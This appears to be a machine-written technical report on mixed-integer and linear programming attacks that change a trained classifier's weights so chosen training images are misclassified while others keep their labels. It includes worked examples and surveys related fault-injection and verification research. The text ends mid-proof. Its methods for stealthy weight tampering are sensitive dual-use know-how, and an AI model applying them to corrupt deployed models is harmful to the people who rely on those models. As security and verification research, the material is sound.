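# Mixed-integer programming attacks that change a trained network's weights to misclassify chosen training samples

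## What the attack does and what the attacker needs

A mixed-integer programming attack changes a trained neural network's weights so that the network misclassifies chosen samples from its training set. The attacker writes the desired misclassifications as constraints, uses an optimisation solver to find the smallest change to the weights that satisfies them, and overwrites the old weights with the new ones.

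An attacker might target a network that classifies handwritten digits and correctly labels three training images showing a 3, a 5 and an 8. The attacker wants the network to label the 3 as an 8, the 5 as a 6 and the 8 as a 3, while a thousand other training images keep their current labels. A successful attack does this by slightly changing some of the weights. MNIST, the standard collection of such digits, has 60,000 training images. If every other image kept its label too, the three new errors would lower accuracy on that set by 0.005 percentage points.

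Few if any published papers study this attack with both real-valued weights and a mixed-integer solver, so most of the evidence comes from related work. Repair methods change a network's parameters so that given samples receive the correct labels, which is the same mathematics with the opposite aim. Other researchers have attacked weights one stored bit at a time, or real-valued weights with other kinds of algorithm.

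### The problem in symbols

The classifiers in question are stacks of layers. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a vector of biases $b$, and applies the ReLU activation, $\max(0, s)$, which passes positive values and turns negative ones into zero. With $h^{(0)} = x$ for the input and $K$ layers in all,

$$h^{(k)} = \max\left(0,\; W^{(k)} h^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}\right), \quad k = 1, \dots, K-1, \qquad z = W^{(K)} h^{(K-1)} + b^{(K)}.$$

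The last hidden layer outputs the sample's feature vector $h^{(K-1)}$, written $h$ for short. The entries of $z$ are the logits, one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. Many networks then apply a softmax to convert the logits into probabilities, but this preserves their order and so doesn't change the predicted class. The parameters $\theta$ are all the weights and biases, and $\delta$ is the attacker's change to them.

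The difficulty of changing a label depends on the margin, which is the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of a rival class. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) illustrates this with a simple network and one fixed input. As the change to the final layer's weights grows, the margin shrinks, but the predicted class initially stays the same. When the change reaches a critical size, the margin is zero and the input lies on the boundary between the two classes, so a slightly larger change would flip the label.

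Let $C$ be the set of chosen samples, each with a wrong label $t_i$ that the attacker has picked for it, and let $P$ be the set of preserved samples, each with the label $p_i$ that the network gives it now. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to}$$

$$z_{t_i}(x_i; \theta + \delta) - z_j(x_i; \theta + \delta) \ge \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } i \in C \text{ and every class } j \ne t_i,$$

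$$z_{p_i}(x_i; \theta + \delta) - z_j(x_i; \theta + \delta) \ge \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } i \in P \text{ and every class } j \ne p_i.$$

The targeted attack looks for the smallest weight change that gives the intended wrong label the highest score on every chosen sample and keeps the current label's score highest on every preserved sample. The small positive constant $\varepsilon$ rules out ties. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, so it only requires that some other class score higher than the current one on each chosen sample.

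Which change $\delta$ is smallest depends on how size is measured. The ℓ0 size is the number of changed parameters, the ℓ1 size is the sum of the absolute changes, the ℓ2 size is the Euclidean length of $\delta$, and the ℓ∞ size is the largest absolute change to any single parameter.

In *Fault Sneaking Attack*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) use nearly the same formulation, also in terms of $\theta$ and $\delta$, but turn the label requirements into penalties in the objective. An algorithm can then accept a penalty in exchange for a smaller change, leaving a chosen sample correctly labelled. Constraints prevent this because every valid solution must satisfy them.

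### Mixed-integer programs and branch and bound

A linear program minimises a linear function of real-valued variables under linear constraints. Solvers can handle very large linear programs. A mixed-integer program (MIP) requires some of the variables to be whole numbers, often 0 or 1. If its objective and constraints are linear, it is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). In a weight attack, the 0-1 variables can represent choices such as whether a given parameter changes, which wrong class the network predicts in an untargeted attack, or whether a ReLU in a hidden layer passes its input or outputs zero.

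A hundred yes-or-no variables allow about $10^{30}$ combinations, far too many to try. Branch and bound, the standard method for solving mixed-integer programs, avoids trying most of them, and a very small attack can illustrate how.

Suppose one chosen sample has a margin of 2.9 over the target class and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, so the target's logit must rise by 3. The attacker may raise three of the target class's output weights, each by at most 1. For this sample the features that those weights multiply are 2, 2 and 1. There are no preserved samples, and the attacker wants to touch as few weights as possible. With $u_i = 1$ if weight $i$ changes and 0 if it does not, the program is

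$$\min \; u_1 + u_2 + u_3 \quad \text{subject to} \quad 2\delta_1 + 2\delta_2 + \delta_3 \ge 3, \quad 0 \le \delta_i \le u_i, \quad u_i \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The condition $\delta_i \le u_i$ is a big-M constraint, a linear constraint that a 0-1 variable switches on or off using a constant $M$, usually large but here equal to 1. The weight can move by up to 1 if $u_i = 1$ and cannot move if $u_i = 0$.

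The solver first relaxes the program by letting each $u_i$ take any value between 0 and 1. The result is a linear program, and its solution is $u_1 = 1$, $u_2 = 0.5$, $u_3 = 0$, for a total of 1.5 changed weights. This solution isn't valid for the original program, because each weight is either changed or not. But relaxing a program only adds options, so every valid solution changes at least 1.5 weights. Since the number of changed weights must be whole, the lower bound is 2.

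Next the solver branches on the fractional variable, solving $u_2 = 0$ and $u_2 = 1$ as separate problems. With $u_2 = 0$, the relaxation gives $u_1 = u_3 = 1$. These values are whole numbers, so this is a genuine attack that changes two weights. With $u_2 = 1$, the relaxation gives $u_1 = 0.5$ and a cost of 1.5, which again rounds up to 2. That branch can't improve on the attack already found, so the solver prunes it without branching further. No branches remain, which proves that two weights is the optimum.

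Gradient search can find a working change but, unlike this method, cannot prove that no smaller one exists. If the relaxation has no solution in any branch, the solver has proved that no permitted change causes the intended misclassification. Pruning may eliminate few branches, and in the worst case their number grows exponentially with the number of 0-1 variables.

Extra requirements are also easy to add to the MILP. *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs* (2017), which used a MILP to alter input images, not weights, added a few linear constraints to make the wrong digit's final activation exceed every other by at least 20%. An attacker who changes the weights can require a margin in the same way.

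### What the attacker must have

The attack makes strong assumptions about access. The attacker must be able to read every parameter, because the constraints contain their values, and to change the parameters that the solution alters. Security researchers call full knowledge of a network "white-box" access, and this attack requires write access as well. Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network's structure, its parameters and where each one is stored in memory, and can set any parameter to any value that the number format allows. They justify the assumption that the attacker can change parameters by pointing to hardware techniques that alter memory from outside, such as laser beams and "row hammer", which repeatedly accesses one memory location in rapid succession to disturb its neighbours. An attacker who distributes a modified copy of a network doesn't need these techniques,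 because they can edit the parameters in the file before publishing it.

The attacker must also have the chosen samples and the preserved ones. Zhao and colleagues do not assume that the attacker knows the training data, because users of a system can seldom see it, but their method still needs some images. Targeting training samples limits the possible attackers to insiders and people who attack networks trained on public data.

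The attacker doesn't need to retrain the network or alter its inputs. The altered network misclassifies the same chosen image that the original classified correctly. In *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2022) sort attacks by the stage at which they occur. Poisoning happens during training, weight changes happen during deployment, and adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a fixed network) are used during inference.

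The mathematics allows any input as a chosen sample, not just those in the training set. Training samples are natural targets because they form a finite, known list. With ten classes, each sample contributes nine inequalities, so the three chosen and thousand preserved digits above give 9,027. Anyone can check whether the attack worked by running the altered network on those 1,003 images. If the goal were to misread every picture of a 3, there would be no complete list to check, so the attacker could only estimate success from a sample.

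The closest precedent for the whole scheme is a small experiment by Papusha, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Incorrect by Construction*. They specified one set of input-output pairs to keep and another to change, then used an SMT solver, which decides whether a collection of logical and arithmetic conditions has any solution. An SMT solver is a different tool from a mixed-integer solver, though both are exact. They let it change only the biases, each by at most 0.25. Their network read MNIST digits, each compressed to 100 numbers, with 93.0% accuracy. They searched for changes that would keep the correct label on one image of each digit and make the network read one further image, a 1, as a 7.

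After four hours the solver returned biases that met all eleven constraints. If none had existed, it would have returned a proof of that. But averaged over two such runs, overall accuracy fell to 87.4%, and accuracy on 1s fell from 97.6% to 73.9%. The constraints covered only eleven images, and only one of the ten preserved images was a 1, so they did almost nothing to keep the other 1s correctly classified.

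### How it differs from data poisoning

Weight attacks are easy to confuse with data poisoning because both corrupt the weights and involve training samples. In dataset poisoning, as *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (Khalid, Hanif and Shafique, 2021) describes it, the attacker tampers with the training data, which then shape the parameters. A weight attack leaves the training data unchanged and alters the weights directly after training, so that the network misclassifies chosen training samples.

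*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) uses three groups of constraints to write poisoning as a MIP. The first describes the permitted tampering, with a 0-1 variable for each training sample that marks whether the attacker modified it, and a limit on how many samples may be modified. The second encodes the gradient computations and parameter updates of training. The third evaluates the trained model at test time. A weight attack needs only the evaluation constraints, because the unknown is the weight change $\delta$ itself and the program has no training steps to reproduce. This removes much of the difficulty, but the attacker must have write access to the weights.

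### The first weight attacks

The idea of misleading a network through small, deliberate changes to its parameters goes back to *Fault injection attack on deep neural network* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2017), which *SNIFF* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2020) calls the seminal work in the field. The 2017 paper introduced two methods, the single bias attack and the gradient descent attack, neither of which uses mixed-integer programming. Both were tested in software. *DeepLaser* (2018), which later tried laser faults on real hardware, notes that the 2017 paper left open whether anyone could carry out such attacks physically.

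The single bias attack changes one parameter, usually by raising the output bias of the class the attacker wants the network to predict. *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2021) summarises the observation behind the attack, which is that some parameters control the outputs linearly. Adding $\beta$ to an output bias, for example, raises that class's logit by exactly $\beta$. In *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*, Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021) write that changing a hidden-layer bias can also work, but only in networks with ReLU activations and only if the change is severe.

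The single bias attack raises the target class's logit by $\beta$ for every input. If the chosen image of a 3 has a margin of 4 over the class 8, the attacker must raise the bias of 8 by a little more than 4, and every other image whose margin over 8 is 4 or less is then also classified as an 8. The more confidently the network classified the chosen image, the more other images are misclassified with it. Khalid and colleagues therefore describe it as an attack for cases where stealth does not matter.

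Changing several output biases does not solve this, since each still shifts all samples equally. Suppose the attacker wants one image of a 3 read as a 5 and one image of a 5 read as a 3. The first requires the bias of 5 to increase relative to the bias of 3, and the second requires the reverse, so no choice of output biases achieves both. On MNIST, Zhao and colleagues could misclassify one or two images by changing only the last layer's biases, but with four images the success rate was zero, even though they had not required any other image to keep its label.

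The gradient descent attack resembles the fast gradient sign method, a well-known way of altering inputs, but Breier and colleagues explain that it uses the gradient to guide changes to the network's internal parameters instead. It changes too many parameters, so a compression step follows. Zhao and colleagues describe this step as repeatedly setting the smallest remaining change to zero and checking that the attack still works. Dumont and colleagues report that even after compression, the attack needs to alter hundreds of parameters in a typical image network.

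Compression limits the damage to other inputs only indirectly, by leaving most parameters unchanged. Zhao and colleagues found that, in the best cases, misclassifying a single image with the 2017 methods lowered test accuracy by 3.86 percentage points on MNIST and 2.35 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. On MNIST's 10,000 test images, that is almost 400 additional errors. The constraints on preserved samples limit the damage directly, by ruling out any $\delta$ that changes the label of a specified image.

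## Changing the weights compared with changing the input

Most research on fooling trained networks alters the input and not the weights. Researchers had written mixed-integer programs for that problem by 2017, and a weight attack can reuse their central part, a linear encoding of the ReLU. An input attack treats the weights as constants and the input as variable, while a weight attack does the reverse. This affects how hard the program is to solve, the size of the smallest change that works and which defences are effective.

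### The program for altering an input

In an input attack the weights and biases are constants and the altered image $x'$ is the unknown. Everything in the network is then linear except the ReLUs. Let $v$ be the value that enters one ReLU and $y = \max(0, v)$ the value that leaves it, and suppose $v$ can only lie between a negative lower bound $L$ and a positive upper bound $U$. One 0-1 variable $a$ and four inequalities describe the ReLU exactly:

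$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge v, \qquad y \le U a, \qquad y \le v - L(1 - a), \qquad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

When $a = 1$, the ReLU is on. The last inequality becomes $y \le v$, so $y = v$ because $y \ge v$ also holds, and $y \ge 0$ rules out negative $v$. When $a = 0$, the ReLU is off. The inequality $y \le Ua$ becomes $y \le 0$, so $y = 0$ because $y \ge 0$ also holds, and $y \ge v$ rules out positive $v$. The other upper limit in each case ($y \le U$ when the ReLU is on, $y \le v - L$ when it is off) holds for every permitted $v$, so it has no effect. These are big-M constraints, with $U$ and $-L$ as the constants.

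The solver needs numbers for the bounds $L$ and $U$ on $v$. *Feed-Forward Neural Networks as a Mixed-Integer Program* (Aftabi, Moradi and Mahroo, 2024) describes the common method, interval arithmetic, which computes the bounds one layer at a time, starting from the input. If $v = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 1$ and both pixels lie between 0 and 1, then $v$ is smallest at $x_1 = 0, x_2 = 1$ and largest at $x_1 = 1, x_2 = 0$, so $L = -2$ and $U = 3$. If the bounds show that $v$ never changes sign, the ReLU is "stable", meaning that it always outputs $v$ or always outputs zero, so the program needs no 0-1 variable for it.

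Tight bounds matter because branch and bound starts by letting $a$ take fractional values. At $v = 1$ the true output is 1. With $L = -2$ and $U = 3$, the relaxed constraints allow any $y$ from 1 to 1.8. With the loose bounds $-100$ and $100$, they allow any $y$ from 1 to 50.5, so the relaxation barely constrains the network and the solver can prune few branches.

The whole program for a targeted attack with the smallest ℓ1 change is

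$$\min \sum_j d_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad -d_j \le x'_j - x_j \le d_j, \quad 0 \le x'_j \le 1,$$

$$h^{(0)} = x', \qquad v^{(k)} = W^{(k)} h^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}, \qquad z = W^{(K)} h^{(K-1)} + b^{(K)},$$

$$z_t - z_j \ge \varepsilon \quad \text{for every class } j \ne t,$$

with the four ReLU inequalities linking each entry of $v^{(k)}$ to the matching entry of $h^{(k)}$ in every hidden layer. Each $d_j$ is at least the absolute change to pixel $j$, and minimising the sum makes it equal to that change. Replacing all the $d_j$ with a single variable $d$ and minimising $d$ gives the smallest ℓ∞ change instead. To verify a network, a researcher fixes the permitted change in advance and looks for any solution. If none exists for any wrong class, the solver has proved that no image within that distance fools the network.

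### How far exact methods have come on inputs

In 2017, *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs* applied this program to five MNIST networks with 24 to 70 ReLUs. The aim was to make the network read each digit as the one five places later, counting from 0 again after 9, so that a 0 was read as a 5 and a 6 as a 1. Changing a few well-chosen pixels was often enough. With a five-minute limit on a laptop, the solver proved its answer optimal in only 7% of runs on the largest network. That rose to 67% after the researchers tightened the bounds by solving two smaller programs for every ReLU. Networks with 104 and 186 ReLUs took an hour or more.

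Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, verified much larger networks, mainly by proving that most ReLUs were stable, meaning that they stayed on or stayed off under every allowed change to the input. One of their MNIST networks had 4,804 ReLUs, but only about 121 could switch for a typical image when each pixel could change by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The solver took 3.5 seconds per image. It found a successful attack for 4.38% of the test set, including the 1.89% that the network misclassified without any alteration, and proved the rest safe within that limit. A strong gradient attack had succeeded on 4.11%, so it had missed some vulnerable images.

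Verification time again depended heavily on the bounds. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced the separate $L$ and $U$ with a single symmetric constant, the average time rose from 3.5 seconds to about 4,600, most of it spent computing bounds. The training method also mattered. A network with the same architecture but trained differently had 546 unstable ReLUs, took 136 seconds per image, and left some images undecided. The largest network they verified had 107,496 ReLUs and exceeded the 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of its images, but it was an easy case in one respect, because it had been trained so heavily for robustness that it labelled only 27% of ordinary test photographs correctly.

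General MIP solvers have since become less competitive with specialised programs. In *E-Globe*, Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) note that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. In their tests, the MIP running time grew exponentially with the number of 0-1 variables. Their method narrows an interval containing the smallest possible margin and stops once the interval is short enough, so it does not always have to determine whether each ReLU is active or inactive.

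The annual verification competition shows the same shift. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025) and eleven in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, computes bounds quickly on graphics processors, combines them with a branch-and-bound method designed for neural networks, and uses a MIP only for smaller networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

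The organisers also had to change the rules to account for rounding. A verifier may model the network with exact real numbers, but the network runs in floating-point arithmetic, so an image just across a decision boundary in the exact model may fall on the other side when the network runs. The organisers therefore ran every claimed attack through one fixed software setup. Weight attacks have the same problem, which is a reason to choose an $\varepsilon$ larger than the rounding error.

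### Making the weights the variables

In a weight attack, the images are constants and the weight change $\delta$ is the unknown. If the attacker changes the first hidden layer, the value entering a ReLU is $v = (w + \delta) \cdot x + b$. This is linear in $\delta$ because $x$ is known, and the four ReLU inequalities stay the same. The bounds $L$ and $U$ now depend on how much the weights may change. If no weight may change by more than $r$, $v$ changes by at most $r$ times the sum of the absolute pixel values.

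Altering 1,003 images requires solving 1,003 independent programs, which Tjeng and colleagues point out can run in parallel. A weight attack instead has to solve one program for all 1,003 images, because they pass through the same altered network and a single $\delta$ must work for all of them. Each image still needs its own 0-1 variables, since a ReLU can be on for one image and off for another. For a network with 24 ReLUs, an input attack on one image has at most 24 such variables, while a weight attack on the first layer with 1,003 images has up to 24,072.

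Changing a single layer keeps the program linear, because the later layers multiply their inputs by fixed weights, but changing two successive layers creates products of unknowns, which a MILP cannot include. For example, if an active hidden unit outputs $3(1 + \delta_1)$ and the next layer multiplies this by $2 + \delta_2$, the result contains the term $3\delta_1\delta_2$. *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs* gives such products as the reason its model does not suit training, where the weights are unknown too. Aftabi and colleagues describe an exact linear replacement for these products when hidden units output only 0 or 1, but it does not apply to ReLUs, which can output any non-negative number.

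The program is simplest when the attack changes only the output layer. Each sample's feature vector $h$ is then constant, so the program has no ReLU variables and no products of variables.

### The smallest change for one sample

For one sample and a linear output layer, both attacks have a smallest ℓ2 change that needs no solver. Let $s$ be the class the network predicts now, $t$ the class with the second-highest logit, and $w_s$ and $w_t$ their rows of output weights. The margin is

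$$m = (w_s - w_t) \cdot h + b_s - b_t.$$

The input attacker changes what enters the layer, from $h$ to $h + \Delta$. (In a classifier without hidden layers, $h$ is the image itself.) To bring the two classes level, the change must satisfy $(w_s - w_t) \cdot \Delta = -m$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is never larger in size than the product of their lengths, so $m \le \|w_s - w_t\| \, \|\Delta\|$ and

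$$\|\Delta\| \ge \frac{m}{\|w_s - w_t\|}.$$

The two sides are equal when $\Delta$ points directly against $w_s - w_t$, that is, when $\Delta = -m\,(w_s - w_t)/\|w_s - w_t\|^2$.

The weight attacker keeps $h$ and the biases fixed and adds $\delta_s$ and $\delta_t$ to the two rows. The classes are level when $(\delta_t - \delta_s) \cdot h = m$. Joining the two changes into one long vector $(\delta_s, \delta_t)$ turns this condition into a dot product with $(-h, h)$, whose length is $\sqrt{2}\,\|h\|$. The same inequality then gives

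$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,\|h\|},$$

with equality when $\delta_t = m h / (2\|h\|^2)$ and $\delta_s = -\delta_t$. The cheapest attack lowers the current class by half the margin and raises its rival by the other half. In both cases any slightly longer step in the same direction puts $t$ above $s$.

With $h = (2, 1)$, $w_s = (1, 0)$, $w_t = (0, 1)$ and zero biases, the logits are 2 and 1, so $m = 1$. The input attacker moves $h$ by $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.707$, to $(1.5, 1.5)$, where both logits are 1.5. The weight attacker needs a change of $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.316$, which moves $w_s$ to $(0.8, -0.1)$ and $w_t$ to $(0.2, 1.1)$. With the original $h$, both logits are again 1.5.

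The distances 0.707 and 0.316 can't be compared directly to judge whether the weights are easier to attack, because they have different units. The 0.707 is a distance between feature vectors, while the 0.316 is a distance between weights, which are measured in logits per unit of feature. Multiplying every feature by 10 and dividing every output weight by 10 leaves all the logits unchanged but changes the two distances to 7.07 and 0.0316. A ReLU network allows this rescaling between its layers without changing its predictions.

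The rescaling does not change relative sizes. The input attacker changes $h$ by 31.6% of its length, and the weight attacker changes the two rows by 22.4% of their combined length. For any pair of rows, the relative weight change never exceeds the relative input change, because $\|w_s - w_t\|$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{2}$ times the combined length. Even so, there is no common scale for comparing the effort an attacker needs to change a percentage of a weight matrix with the effort needed to change a percentage of an image.

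The weight formula agrees with Theorem 3.1 of *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, published in January 2026. The theorem takes the desired new logits $\tilde{y}$ as given and finds the smallest change to one layer that produces them. For the output layer and one sample, that change is $(\tilde{y} - y)\,h^\top / \|h\|^2$, which has length $\|\tilde{y} - y\| / \|h\|$. The smallest logit change that ties $s$ and $t$ moves each by $m/2$, so $\|\tilde{y} - y\| = m/\sqrt{2}$ and the weight change has length $m/(\sqrt{2}\,\|h\|)$, as above. Raising only the rival's logit by $m$ would require a weight change of length $m/\|h\|$, or 0.447 in the example.

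The paper also compared the theorem's minimums with changes found by gradient training on a five-layer network. For one input, the theorem's minimum for the output layer was 0.105, and the smallest trained change that flipped the label was 0.112. No successful change in any layer was smaller than its theoretical minimum.

### Robustness to one change does not give robustness to the other

Both formulas divide the same margin, but the divisor depends on $\|w_s - w_t\|$ for input changes and on $\|h\|$ for weight changes. The smallest input change that flips the label can therefore shrink sharply while the smallest weight change stays the same. In the example, adding $(10, -20)$ to $w_s$ leaves the logits for $h = (2, 1)$ unchanged, because $10 \times 2 - 20 \times 1 = 0$. The smallest weight change is still 0.316, but $w_s - w_t$ is now $(11, -21)$, so the smallest input change falls from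 0.707 to 0.042.

That change to $w_s$ is enormous, but in a real network small changes to many weights can have the same effect. Yu, Wang and Gao (2022), in *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, prove this for networks with one sufficiently wide hidden layer, under some conditions on the weights. They choose a direction at right angles to the image, with no entry larger than 1, and add a small multiple $\gamma$ of it to every hidden unit's weights, or subtract it. The image still produces exactly the same values as before. If each pixel then moves by up to $\eta$ along that direction, the value entering every hidden unit shifts by at least $\eta\gamma(n - 1)$, where $n$ is the number of pixels. For an MNIST image with $n = 784$, $\gamma = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the shift is about 0.78 in every unit, and the effects add up across a wide layer.

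Their experiments used gradient training, not a mixed-integer program. The training first raised the network's loss on adversarially altered images, then restored its accuracy on ordinary ones. Each weight could change by at most a set percentage of its value, and the attack also altered the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale values inside the network. Yu and colleagues had trained both target networks to resist altered CIFAR-10 images. The table gives their results for changes of up to 10%, with random changes of the same size for comparison. The last column shows accuracy when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range.

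| Network | Weights | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet56 | Original | 83% | 49% |
| ResNet56 | Random change | 81% | 46% |
| ResNet56 | Attack | 87% | 1% |
| VGG19 | Original | 80% | 45% |
| VGG19 | Random change | 78% | 34% |
| VGG19 | Attack | 77% | 8% |

ResNet56 became more accurate on unaltered images as it lost its robustness. Training for robustness usually lowers this accuracy somewhat, so the attack may have reversed that effect. Anyone who checked only this accuracy would have thought the altered network was better. The accuracy figures for altered images come from a gradient attack, which can miss vulnerable images, so the true accuracy may be even lower.

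The same paper has a variant closer to this report's subject, in which the altered network misclassifies one whole class of ordinary images. With weight changes of up to 4%, VGG19 labelled only 3% of that class correctly, but kept 78% accuracy on the other classes and 40% on altered images from them. Training VGG19 against altered images had not protected it from this attack. As the table shows, VGG19 was also much easier to damage at random than ResNet56, although the two had started with similar robustness to altered images.

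### Access, persistence and defences

An attacker who changes the input does not need write access to the model, but must control what the network receives and supply the adversarial image again for each prediction. A network with altered weights keeps misclassifying the chosen samples until someone restores the original weights. Reloading the model from a clean file removes a change made only in memory, but a change to the file itself persists through restarts.

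The two kinds of attack also leave evidence in different places. An adversarial image can look normal to a person, but a system that records its inputs keeps a copy. A weight attack leaves the recorded inputs clean and the evidence in the parameters. Comparing the parameters with a trusted copy exposes even a tiny change. Without such a copy, the defender has to rely on the network's behaviour. Yu and colleagues counted an attack as failed if accuracy fell below 90% of its original value, because users would notice. An attack on three training images would leave accuracy well above that threshold.

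Most defences protect against only one kind of attack, such as filtering suspicious inputs to catch adversarial images or checking the model file's integrity to catch changed weights. A proof from an exact verifier holds for the weights it was computed with. If an attacker changes a weight that the proof relied on, a network certified against altered inputs loses its certificate, and the defender must run the verification again.

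An altered image leaves every other prediction exactly as it was, but altered weights take part in all of them. The formula for the smallest change shows how. For another sample with feature vector $g$, the cheapest attack on $h$ changes the margin between $s$ and $t$ by

$$-m\,\frac{g \cdot h}{\|h\|^2}.$$

Features that have passed through a ReLU are never negative, so $g \cdot h$ is never negative either, and the attack pushes every other sample towards $t$ or leaves it where it was. In the example, a second image with features $(3, 2)$ starts with the same margin of 1 as the chosen image. The weight change that only just brings the chosen image to the boundary lowers the second image's margin by 1.6, to $-0.6$, which puts it well past the boundary.

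## Changing only the output layer

Attacks on stored weights often change only the output layer. *One-bit Flip is All You Need* (2023) calls this the "most classical setting" and gives the practical reason that almost all networks have such a layer. Changing only this layer also simplifies the solver's problem. Each sample's feature vector stays constant, so every logit is linear in the unknown changes, and a targeted attack needs no 0-1 variables.

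No published paper seems to use exactly this program as an attack. Zhao and colleagues pursue the same goal with ADMM, which alternates between two easier subproblems and does not guarantee the smallest change. Bai and colleagues write a mixed-integer program, but its unknowns are stored bits. *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) comes closest. It computes the smallest output-layer changes that make a network mislabel images it was trained to give particular labels.

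### The program

The attacker first runs the original network once on every sample and records the feature vectors $h_i$. The hidden layers play no further part, so the same program works for a convolutional network or any other design with a linear last layer. The unknowns are $\delta_j$, the change to class $j$'s row of weights, and $\beta_j$, the change to its bias. The new logit of class $j$ for sample $i$ is

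$$z_{ij} = (w_j + \delta_j) \cdot h_i + b_j + \beta_j.$$

For a targeted attack with the smallest ℓ1 size, the attacker solves

$$\min \; \sum_j \Big( e_j + \sum_k d_{jk} \Big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad -d_{jk} \le \delta_{jk} \le d_{jk}, \quad -e_j \le \beta_j \le e_j,$$

$$z_{i t_i} - z_{ij} \ge \gamma \quad \text{for every } i \in C \text{ and } j \ne t_i,$$

$$z_{i p_i} - z_{ij} \ge \gamma \quad \text{for every } i \in P \text{ and } j \ne p_i.$$

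As in the input attack, each $d_{jk}$ and $e_j$ equals the absolute value of the change it bounds at the optimum. The safety margin $\gamma$ replaces $\varepsilon$ and should also exceed the rounding error. If a preserved sample already has a margin below $\gamma$, requiring $\gamma$ would force changes that strengthen a correct prediction, so it is better to require only the current margin for that sample.

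When only the output layer changes, the objective and constraints are linear, so the attack is an ordinary linear program. For a network with 150 features and ten classes, and an attacker with three chosen images and a thousand preserved ones, the program has 1,510 parameters to change, 1,510 variables that measure the changes, 9,027 inequalities for the labels and 3,020 for the absolute values.

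An untargeted attack does need 0-1 variables, because "any wrong label" is a choice between alternatives. Let $s_i$ be the current label of chosen sample $i$, and let $u_{ij} = 1$ mean that class $j$ must beat it. The constraints for that sample become

$$z_{ij} - z_{i s_i} \ge \gamma - M_{ij}(1 - u_{ij}) \quad \text{for every } j \ne s_i, \qquad \sum_{j \ne s_i} u_{ij} = 1, \qquad u_{ij} \in \{0, 1\}.$$

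The selected class's score must exceed the current class's score by at least $\gamma$. For every other class, the constant $M_{ij}$ loosens the inequality so that it always holds. Class $j$ doesn't need the highest score overall, because the sample is misclassified if any other class outscores $s_i$.

Limiting the size of the changes makes it possible to choose a large enough $M_{ij}$. If no parameter may move by more than $r$, and class $s_i$ currently leads class $j$ by $m_{ij}$, that lead can grow to at most $m_{ij} + 2r(\|h_i\|_1 + 1)$, where $\|h_i\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the features. $M_{ij}$ can then be set to this bound plus $\gamma$. For $h = (2, 1)$, a lead of 1, $r = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, this gives $M_{ij} = 17.1$.

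The attacker could avoid 0-1 variables by solving a separate linear program for each possible wrong label and keeping the solution with the lowest objective value. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) describes two similar options for input attacks. Earlier researchers solved one program per wrong label, while the alternative is a single program with one 0-1 variable per wrong label. For one chosen image and ten classes, nine linear programs are enough. But if ten chosen images share the same weight change, there are $9^{10}$ combinations of wrong labels, or about 3.5 billion, so branch and bound becomes the sensible choice.

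### A worked example

In a two-class example, classes A and B have rows $w_A = (1, 0)$ and $w_B = (0, 1)$, with zero biases and $\gamma = 0.1$. The attacker wants to move the sample with features $(2, 1)$ from A to B. The sample with features $(3, 2)$ must stay in A, and the one with features $(1, 3)$ must stay in B.

Without the preserved samples, the smallest change adds 0.55 to B's first weight. That weight multiplies the target sample's largest feature, 2, so B's logit rises from 1 to 2.1, above A's 2. But the same weight multiplies a 3 in the first preserved sample, where B's logit rises from 2 to 3.65, above A's 3. With all three samples in the program, the smallest change lowers B's second weight by 0.2 and raises B's bias by 1.3, for an ℓ1 size of 1.5. The table gives the logits of A and B, in that order.

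| Features | Required label | Original | B's first weight +0.55 | B's second weight −0.2, bias +1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | B | 2, 1 | 2, 2.1 | 2, 2.1 |
| (3, 2) | A | 3, 2 | 3, 3.65 (wrong) | 3, 2.9 |
| (1, 3) | B | 1, 3 | 1, 3.55 | 1, 3.7 |

The higher bias raises B's score by 1.3 for every sample. The lower second weight reduces that score by 0.2 for the chosen sample and by 0.4 for $(3, 2)$, which keeps A ahead there by 0.1.

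A short calculation proves that no smaller change works. Only the difference between B's changes and A's matters, so let $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_0$ be the changes to B's first weight, second weight and bias, minus the matching changes for A. The chosen sample and the sample $(3, 2)$ require

$$2q_1 + q_2 + q_0 \ge 1.1, \qquad 3q_1 + 2q_2 + q_0 \le 0.9.$$

Multiplying the first inequality by 3 and the second by 2 gives $6q_1 + 3q_2 + 3q_0 \ge 3.3$ and $6q_1 + 4q_2 + 2q_0 \le 1.8$. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

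$$q_0 - q_2 \ge 1.5.$$

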